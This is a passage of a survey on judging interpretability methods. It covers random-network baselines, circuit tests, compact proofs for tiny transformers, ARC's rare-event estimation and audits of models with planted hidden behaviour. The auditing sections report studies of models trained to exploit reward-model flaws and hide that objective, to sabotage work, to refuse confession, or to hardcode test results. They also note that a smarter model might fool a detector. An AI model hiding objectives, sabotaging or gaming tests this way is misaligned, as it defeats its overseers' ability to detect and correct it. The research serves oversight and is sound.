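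L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the stated distribution, such as "what would the output be if this head were ablated?" and D measures the difference between the two answers. They would report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and a comparison with suitable null models. If several explanations tie, they would report all of them.

Circuit faithfulness and probe accuracy are both special cases of this formula. Like them, L is an average, so it can hide a rare but serious error. Researchers also choose the questions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that they could choose ones that favour their preferred explanation. The framework makes that choice visible but doesn't prevent it. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

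### What each null model can rule out

A random network is only one possible null model. Each one destroys something different, so beating it supports a different conclusion.

| What the researchers randomize | What stays the same | What a better real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and inputs | Training contributed to the result |
| All weights except the embeddings | Also the learned token vectors | Later layers learned something relevant |
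| One block of layers | The rest of the network | That block's weights matter |
| The labels a probe learns from | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the labels |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | All the information in the layer | Individual neurons are meaningful units |
| The autoencoder's encoder | The trained network | Learning when to activate each feature helped |

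Passing one of these tests may be no evidence that an interpretation would pass another. A sentiment probe on a randomly initialized BERT could easily beat a shuffled-label baseline, because the activations carry information about sentiment, but the result would tell us nothing about the effects of training. A linear probe would normally do equally well after a random rotation of the activations, so comparing it with a probe on rotated activations is useless. Random rotation is a sensible baseline for descriptions of neurons, and the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues showed their annotators served much the same purpose.

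### Circuits against random circuits

The natural null model for a circuit is a random subset of the same network's connections. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues used random circuits for some tests and stricter standards for others. They examined four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers and two in models built by the Tracr compiler, for which the correct circuit is known.

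Their three strict tests work as follows:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, within ten percentage points.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the rest of the model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter more than connections on a random path added to the circuit. Specifically, removing it should change the score more than removing at least 90% of those added connections does.

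| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The paper's main results list docstring as minimal, but its appendix gives the opposite verdict and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections matter more than the random ones.)

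None of the four circuits came close to equivalence with the model. The IOI circuit did best, beating the model on 24% of inputs, while the induction circuit beat it on only 3%. But the test counts how often a circuit beats the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is slightly better on half the inputs and terrible on the other half passes.

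The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is also weaker evidence than it appears. A circuit passes when the test fails to detect a relationship, which is more likely with little data, and the induction dataset has only 40 sequences. The measured dependence was 0.001 for induction, IOI and docstring, but it was significant only for IOI and docstring. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the test misses a real relationship.

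The easier tests compare each circuit with random ones. All four circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even much larger ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the circuits contain important parts, but the test is still easy to pass because a random circuit fails if it omits one essential connection. The test also doesn't measure how closely a circuit matches the model or penalize unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

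Removing the IOI or greater-than circuit by resample ablation did more harm than replacing every connection in the model. One possible reason is context distortion, which affects a model with only some connections replaced, but not one with all of them replaced, because that model processes a single, consistent corrupted input.

### When the random network is right

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that an untrained network, unlike a dead salmon, responds to its input. The salmon couldn't respond to the photographs, so any apparent response in the data had to be an error. But a random network's activations can carry real information about the input. Finding this information with a probe is not an error, and a sparse autoencoder that finds single-token features may be describing the random network correctly.

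*The Dead Salmons* reports that probes on BERT identified parts of speech well at every layer, but only the middle layers did significantly better than random versions of the model. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already available from the tokens themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The useful measure is therefore how much better a probe does on the trained network than on a random one.

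One experiment shows how to measure what a model's trained later layers add to its embeddings. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. They compared the model with 100 versions that kept the learned embeddings but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the last layer of the random versions, this had fallen to 38%. The trained model's layers preserved slightly more of the information, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layer. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the later layers with the whole result, although most of it was already present in the embeddings.

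Whether a positive result on a random network counts against an explanation depends on the claim. It seriously undermines the claim that the model learned to represent sentiment in a given layer, but not the claim that sentiment is decodable from that layer. Equal scores on the trained and random networks also do not show that the trained network ignores the information. BERT might rely heavily on word identities that a random network also preserves, so a probe could score the same on both. Testing whether BERT uses that information would require an intervention on the trained model.

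## Proofs and estimates for small transformers

A comparison with random networks can show that an interpretation reflects something the model learned, but not how much of the model's behaviour it explains. A proof is a much stricter test. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove how well it performs using less computation than running it on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to do this for some very small transformers.

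### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, no neurons, and about 8,300 parameters. GPT-2 small has 15,000 times as many. Training used less than 2.5% of the possible sequences, but the models get 99.92% of all sequences right on average.

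The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Copying works badly for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, have almost no effect.

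An ordinary ablation test supports this account. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy stayed practically the same, at 99.93%. They then asked how much the account could contribute to a proof.

### The length of a proof

Each proof establishes a statement of the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

A program reads the model's weights and calculates b, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

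Someone who does no computation can still prove that accuracy is at least 0%. At the other extreme, running the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. (That looks too high. Going by the sizes of the matrices, one run takes about 65,000 operations, which makes about 2⁴⁰ in total. The shorter proofs would still save a factor of more than 30,000.)

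They wrote 102 proof strategies. One is brute force, one requires compute that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the other 100 are "subcubic", meaning their compute grows more slowly. The table shows averages over the 151 models for some of these strategies.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
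| Subcubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs rely on more of the interpretation and establish less.

Brute force becomes impossible for longer sequences, since there are about 10³⁶ sequences of 20 numbers. But the cubic proof gave an average bound of 88.4% in under two minutes for models that find the largest of 20 numbers.

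### One proof, step by step

Take the sequence 12, 5, 40, 30. The model is right if 40 gets a higher logit than every other number. Pick one wrong answer, and let v(t) be how strongly attending to the number t favours that answer over 40. Let w(t) be the attention t receives before the model rescales the attention to add up to 1. The head's total contribution in favour of the wrong answer is a weighted average over the four numbers:

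S = Σ w(t) v(t) / Σ w(t).

The simplest bound uses the fact that a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The bound is valid but useless because it doesn't rule out a model that ignores 40 completely, so the proven accuracy is 0%.

The cubic proof keeps the attention on the largest number and the final number, 40 and 30, and simplifies the rest. It compares the sequence with two "pure" sequences in which the remaining places hold the same number: 12, 12, 40, 30 and 5, 5, 40, 30. Here is an example with invented values:

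| Number | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | −10 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |

For the original sequence, S is −68/17, or −4.0. For the two pure sequences, it is −64/18 (about −3.6) and −72/16 (−4.5). The original value must lie between these two, because adding their numerators and adding their denominators gives −136/34, which is also −4.0. This holds for any values of w and v. So if the model gets both pure sequences right, it also gets the original right, and the original doesn't need to be checked separately.

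The rest of the proof goes like this:

1. Calculate how much attention each number gets from each possible final number, and what the head copies from it. Store the results.
2. Go through every combination of a largest number, a final number, one other number and how often that other number appears. Calculate S for the least favourable order, and add the largest effect that position could have on what the head copies.
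3. Add the direct effect of the final number. If the total is negative for every wrong answer, the combination is safe.
4. Count the sequences that contain only safe combinations, and treat all others as wrong.

Suppose the largest number is 40, the final one is 30, and 38 of the 40 smaller numbers are safe in the two remaining places. The model is then right on at least 38² of the 40² ways to fill those places with smaller numbers, or about 90%, though the true figure could be 100%.

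There are at most 64³ × 4 combinations, about a million, and about 5 million for sequences of 20 numbers, so the proof remains feasible. The proof requires very little interpretation, mainly that the model consists of a head plus a direct path and that order hardly matters. It doesn't use the fact that attention rises with the size of a number.

### How small errors become large bounds

A subcubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it relies on the head paying very little attention to numbers well below the largest. The proof can then assume the worst about what the head copies from those numbers. This fails when the second-largest number is too close to the largest, and the proof counts the sequence as wrong. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the proof counted about 6.9% of sequences as wrong for this reason.

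Proofs give much weaker bounds when they bound parts of the model separately. Suppose one part adds k to a score and another subtracts the same k, where k can be anything from −10 to 10. The total is always zero, but each part can be as low as −10, so bounding them separately proves only that the total is at least −20. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving what the parts have in common into one of them before taking the minimum. Without this trick, the subcubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

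The method works only when someone knows what the parts have in common. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the result consists almost entirely of one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. After the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. The product of these remainders changed the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85. That is small compared with the scores' rise of about 7 from one number to the next and about 440 from 0 to 63.

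A short proof can't use the figure of 1.85, because calculating it means multiplying out the matrices. Cheaper calculations give looser bounds:

| Calculation | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Best method found that avoids this | 5.7 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch any input | 43 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

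The last bound is six times the whole range of attention scores, so a proof that used it couldn't rule out noise determining where the model attends. The calculation uses the size of each error but not its direction, so it has to allow for the errors lining up in the most harmful way. The errors in the real matrices mostly don't line up. Their product has a size of about 12, while the product of their sizes is 1,932. With more matrices, the bound would probably overestimate by even more.

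Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. But the remainders did contain some structure that the researchers had missed, though apparently not much. When they replaced the entries with random ones of similar size, the error was typically 1.31, about four standard deviations below the real error of 1.85.

The looseness of a bound can still be a useful measure of how good an interpretation is. Some strategies replace the whole attention pattern with its strongest component, and these gave tighter bounds for models in which that component was more dominant. The proofs had the same length, so the difference came from how well the simplification fitted each model. Across strategies, however, proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds, because the researchers used that understanding to leave out more computation.

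*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. This method is stricter than a faithfulness score, but it applies only where someone can turn the explanation into a proof.

### Worst-case inputs and worst-case components

The 95.3% is a bound on average accuracy, but at almost every step the proof assumes the worst about what the unexplained parts of the model might do. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They replace an unexplained component's output with the value that would do the most harm, rather than with a mean or a random sample, so lucky replacements can't raise the score as they could in causal scrubbing.

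The brute-force proof needs no pessimistic assumptions because it runs the whole model on every sequence, without explaining any of it. But its 99.92% is still an average, not a guarantee for worst-case inputs, and a model with that accuracy gets about 13,000 sequences wrong. The average is the right number for someone who wants to know how often the model is right, but not for someone who could be badly hurt by a single mistake.

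The cubic proof is also useful to that person, because the model is right on every sequence in the proof's safe set. An analyst can weight these sequences differently to get a bound for another input distribution. But the bound would be zero if an adversary chose only sequences outside the safe set.

Hadad and colleagues certify circuits in image classifiers against both problems. One of their certificates, described earlier, covers every image in a small region while the components outside the circuit stay at zero. Another keeps the image fixed and lets those components take any value they could have on an image in that region. Circuits found using zero ablation passed this second test in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset, and those found using mean ablation passed in 33% to 63%. The certified circuits always passed and were about the same size, but each took between 3 and 90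 minutes to find.

| Test | Inputs | Components outside the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual circuit score | Average over a sample | A mean, zero or a sampled value |
| Compact proof | Average over all inputs | The most harmful values the proof can't rule out |
| Certificate for inputs | Every image in a region | Zero |
| Certificate for ablation values | Chosen images | Any values that occur in a region |

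Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, which takes more than testing the removal of each component on its own. In one of their examples, a network computes the XOR of its components' outputs, and the right answer is always the second input bit. One component outputs that bit, and two others both output the first bit. A circuit with these three components is right because the two copies of the first bit cancel. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, so an algorithm that tests one removal at a time would keep all three, even though the circuit still works without the two that output the first bit.

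This provably can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't guarantee that property, but a certificate that covers inputs and ablation values together does, under some conditions on the regions. Even then, a smaller circuit made of different components might exist.

### Estimates based on default assumptions

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around the noise problem might be to drop worst-case assumptions and settle for estimates of typical behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization that funded their work, is pursuing this idea.

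Suppose a hundred errors in a network are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 100. ARC treats the errors as independent unless there is a reason not to. The total is then typically around 10 in either direction, and the chance that it reaches 50 is about 3 in 10 million. But if all the errors have a common cause and always share the same sign, the real chance is 50%. The explanation is supposed to include connections like this one. If it leaves one out, the estimate can be badly wrong, which can't happen with a valid proof.

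The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Competing with sampling* compares such estimates with random sampling. If you estimate a model's average output by running it on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that allows an equally accurate estimate in about the same computing time, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

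The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it has to follow from the network's structure. Suppose the default estimate of a model's output is 0, and the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would give an average of about 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the model always outputs 1, there should be a reason, and the explanation should include it.

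An explanation could trivially succeed by stating the average. ARC therefore requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the model, and limits its length to roughly the size of the network. An algorithm uses the explanation, so it may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. This differs greatly from other interpretability work, which usually aims to help a person learn something.

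ARC is mainly interested in rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply their probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes roughly 3 million samples, while seeing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

### Rare events in random networks

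ARC's main published result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of layers of neurons without attention. The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. The largest networks had 256 neurons per layer, or about 330,000 parameters with four hidden layers.

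Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network. To keep this manageable, it tracks only the averages, variances, correlations, and some higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations are from a normal distribution. By default, it treats everything beyond a chosen order as negligible.

In theory, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The proof assumes a simpler kind of neuron than the experiments used. In the experiments with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current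 code is often slower than sampling in practice.

The researchers also tested the new method on rare events. They estimated how often a neuron in the last hidden layer of a four-layer network would receive an input above 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. Someone who drew that many samples and never saw the event could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that its probability was below about 1 in 1,900. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

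These errors are averages over random networks, so the method doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular one. The networks also have no learned structure to explain, because their weights are random. The experiment is good evidence that default assumptions can work well in random networks, but it doesn't test whether anyone can find and use an explanation of a trained one.

### Can either approach scale?

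Proofs probably won't scale to large models. The transformers in *Compact Proofs* have a single attention head, and even for these, the best short proof guarantees an accuracy almost 30 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy. Lengthening the input from 4 numbers to 20 lowered the subcubic bound from 70.2% to 56.1%, although the models were nearly as accurate. A language model has many layers through which errors could compound. A proof also needs a formal definition of the correct output, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for a harmless answer.

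Gross and colleagues reply that they offer proofs as a way to measure understanding, not as a general solution to scaling. They argue that proofs are difficult because people don't understand the networks well enough. This argument is convincing when a bound is loose because someone has missed part of the mechanism, but less convincing for noise. A person could understand everything useful that a network does and still have no short proof that the leftover errors cancel.

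Estimates handle noise better, because they assume by default that errors are independent. But a trained network can contain connections that the default assumptions miss, and the estimate would have to account for them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is to update an explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

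Two results give a little evidence about what happens once training starts. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method has good guarantees only for random weights. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

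In response to the worry that explanations take too much computation to find, ARC argues that finding one should take no more than training the network, within a constant factor. If it took the same amount, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. That seems reasonable, but it is still a conjecture that explanations can be found with so little computation. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton, ARC had found that methods which look inside a model can beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, before it moved to simpler, random networks to work out the theory.

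In *Returning to ARC*, the organization's executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet", and ARC says it is a long way from being able to train leading models with these methods. Even if a method worked on trained networks, someone would have to specify what counts as a catastrophe. ARC proposes using other AI systems to detect catastrophic outputs, but acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector might fool it. In that case, even a perfect estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would underestimate how often catastrophic outputs occur.

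## Auditing models with known hidden behaviour

Researchers can work without a formal definition of bad behaviour by planting a behaviour themselves. They train a model to do something odd, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and see whether the auditor finds it. This gives them ground truth about the behaviour, though not necessarily about the mechanism behind it.

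### A model with a secret

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such a test with four teams of researchers, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from its reward model, the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 made-up flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. They then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit the flaws and hide its objective.

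Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. A fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much interpretability helped beyond reading the data.

AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that agents with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and 42% when the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings. Interpretability and data search were both key to winning. In one example, an agent using the interpretability tools came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with further checks.

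The interpretability tools had an unusual advantage in the original game. Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the synthetic documents, so looking through its features was partly another way of searching the training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried an autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. Questioning the model almost never got it to reveal its secret, even when the questioner already knew it. But one feature was active where the model exploited a flaw, both when it recommended a film and when it gave a country's population in brackets.

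That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so a description based on ordinary text would not have revealed the objective. The researchers were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor.

### Fifty-six models and twelve tools

A single hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. These include flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it and with documents that describe it. They then used both a milder and a stronger method to train the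 models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one of 12 other tools. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

Three of the tools have the target continue a raw piece of text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer whose opening words the auditor has chosen. These tools helped only when a second model generated large batches of prompts for them.

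| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chosen openings, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated conversational tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five tools, including honesty steering, used the model's activations. On models trained with documents and the milder concealment method, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With demonstrations instead of documents, the gain was about one percentage point. On models with the stronger concealment training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone.

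These averages don't show how much the results differ between behaviours. Chat alone detected a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and adding Petri's results reduced this to 37. But adding them raised detection of a tendency to defer to mistaken users from 17 runs to 41. An auditor who chose tools by their average would discard Petri and miss this deference more often.

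*AuditBench* also scored the tools without the auditor, for example by asking a judge who knew the planted behaviour whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools produced good evidence but didn't help the auditor find the behaviour. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it:

- The auditor may not use the tool. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
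- The tool may distract the auditor. Auditors who read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone.
- Recognizing evidence is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Its autoencoder features pointed to programming-contest formats, but the auditor went on asking generic coding questions.

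The gap may shrink with better auditors, since Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a tool's standalone score as a measure of its usefulness.

### What a tool adds to asking

An auditor who succeeds with an interpretability tool might have done just as well by questioning the model better. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling what the model would reveal when asked. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models also learned to explain their real rule, some to explain a false one, and some to give no explanation.

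An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When the explanation was false or missing, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which decodes an intermediate layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer) gave no reliable benefit. These tools mostly picked up which facts the prompt listed and their values, not which facts decided the answer.

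Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

largest possible gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

Here I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the input, the earlier decisions and the explanation. If I is zero, the tool can't improve predictions, however much it reveals about the network's internals.

### Small models with known circuits

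Tests of hidden behaviour don't show whether someone has found the right circuit. To make that testable, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Most of the circuits come from programs compiled with Tracr. The transformers Tracr produces contain mostly zeros and look nothing like trained networks, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to carry out the same algorithms. Geng and colleagues used models from this collection in their study of misranked circuits.

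An existing training method runs the network and the algorithm side by side, swaps matching intermediate values in both, and penalizes the network if its output differs from the algorithm's. A network can avoid this penalty even if components outside the circuit affect its output. Suppose the right output is 3x + 2 and a component in the circuit computes it, while two components outside the circuit add x and subtract x. The network is always right, and swapping the first component's output works as predicted. The effects of the other two cancel unless an experimenter swaps one of them alone. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap a component outside the circuit.

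They trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. Mean ablation also confirmed the circuits, but zero ablation showed effects from components outside them. A likely reason is that the extra penalty lets a component contribute the same constant on every input, which only zero ablation removes, as in the Tracr model that Miller and colleagues studied.

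On this benchmark, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. The two had looked about equally good on circuits that people had found by hand. But the benchmark's networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because of the strict training, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. ACDC's lead may therefore be smaller on ordinary networks.

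### Sixteen saliency methods and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in an image makes the classifier answer "bullfrog", and it can answer "cicada" for a photo that happens to contain a fork. Other triggers change the style of the whole image, for instance by giving it the texture of elephant skin.

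They tested 16 saliency methods on images in which a small patch triggered the hidden behaviour. A good map should highlight the patch, so they measured the correlation between the map and the patch's location. For comparison, they used an edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues had. Only occlusion, which covers part of the image and measures the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

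This is a poor result, because the researchers had already given the methods an image with the trigger in it. The test may also overstate how well occlusion works in general, since occlusion is well suited to a trigger that fits in one small square. The patch's location also isn't quite ground truth about the classifier. If the network recognizes the emoji only by its yellow colour, a faithful map should leave out the eyes and mouth, but this test would give that map a lower score.

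An auditor usually doesn't have an image with the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that generate images to make the network produce a chosen output. They showed these images to people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better than that, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

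### When the behaviour is rare

Planted triggers suit the kind of worst-case test that Anwar and colleagues called for. Casper and colleagues altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger. If a trigger were equally common in a test set, an explanation that ignored it could still match the classifier on 99.97% of images. That explanation would fail an auditing test, because the auditor has to find the trigger.

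An audit can still miss a rare behaviour if it averages its results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester held thousands of conversations, scored each one and wrote a report on each model. The average scores and the reports exposed only one saboteur. A researcher then read some of the highest-scoring conversations and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

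The tester almost always scored and summarized the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but these acts were lost among many conversations with milder problems. If 10 of 2,100 conversations score 9 instead of 1, the average rises by only 0.04. Reading the worst conversations was a simple way to find the sabotage.

The average did badly partly because the two harmless models were more erratic than Anthropic's released Claude models. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence about models that hide their sabotage.

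### Is planted behaviour too easy to find?

A behaviour that researchers plant with a few thousand similar examples may leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found such traces when they compared 33 finetuned models with their originals on the first five tokens of unrelated web text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). In a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference in activations pointed to words such as "culinary". When they added a similar difference, computed for a model trained on risky financial advice, to that model's activations, it answered a request for a joke with advice about high-growth stocks.

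An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as an agent that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to what all their training examples have in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

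In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether some models with planted behaviour are easier to interpret because they show that behaviour more strongly. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied greatly between versions. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. When a second model was taught the quirk using the first model's answers, it was often even harder to interpret.

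A tool's success on one set of planted models is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, let alone on a natural behaviour. Zhong et al. and Gupta et al. reply that failure is still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule or circuit in a small model probably won't find a complicated one in a large model.

This argument holds only if the planted model is easier in every way that matters to the tool. The small gradients in InterpBench are one exception. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found another in 80 of Pando's models. Training had damaged the models' general abilities, and their chat scores were 14% below the original model's. When the researchers retrained them with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its failure on Pando may partly reflect this damage.

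They also tested 19 models from the *Lottery* collection and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This need not conflict with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that realistic models are often harder to read, because a model can be realistic in how it was trained without being realistic in what it can still do, or the reverse.

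Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest repairing a planted model by averaging its weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

With q = 1, the model keeps the full behaviour and all the damage to its other abilities, and with q = 0 it loses both. A value in between can keep most of the behaviour while restoring other abilities. This method was applied to models with planted biases that a real medical model might pick up from its data, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women.

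### Did the training install the intended mechanism?

Two models can show the same planted behaviour for different reasons. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that pursues a general objective, not one with a separate habit for each flaw in the reward model. The replication tested this by leaving five flaws out of the later training. The model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the examples. But the earlier training documents had described these five flaws, so the model could still have learned a separate habit for each.

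How much an auditor needs to know about a model's mechanism depends on the test. An auditor asked what a model does can succeed without knowing the mechanism. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models contain explicit decision trees, and they mainly need to know which facts determine the answer. Claiming to have found the model's objective or circuit requires more evidence, such as the checks on internal components in *InterpBench*.

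### Tuning to the test, and natural cases

Researchers can also adjust a tool until it works on the benchmark. For example, Anthropic developed its agents on the same auditing game it used to test them. It took steps to avoid overfitting but warned that the results might not be representative.

*AuditBench* tuned its tools on 12 models, all with the milder concealment training, and included those models in the final results. The tools that use activations did worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training, none of which were used for tuning. The stronger training may make models harder to audit, but tuning could also explain some of the drop. Testing the tools on behaviours and training methods their developers had never seen would help separate the two explanations.

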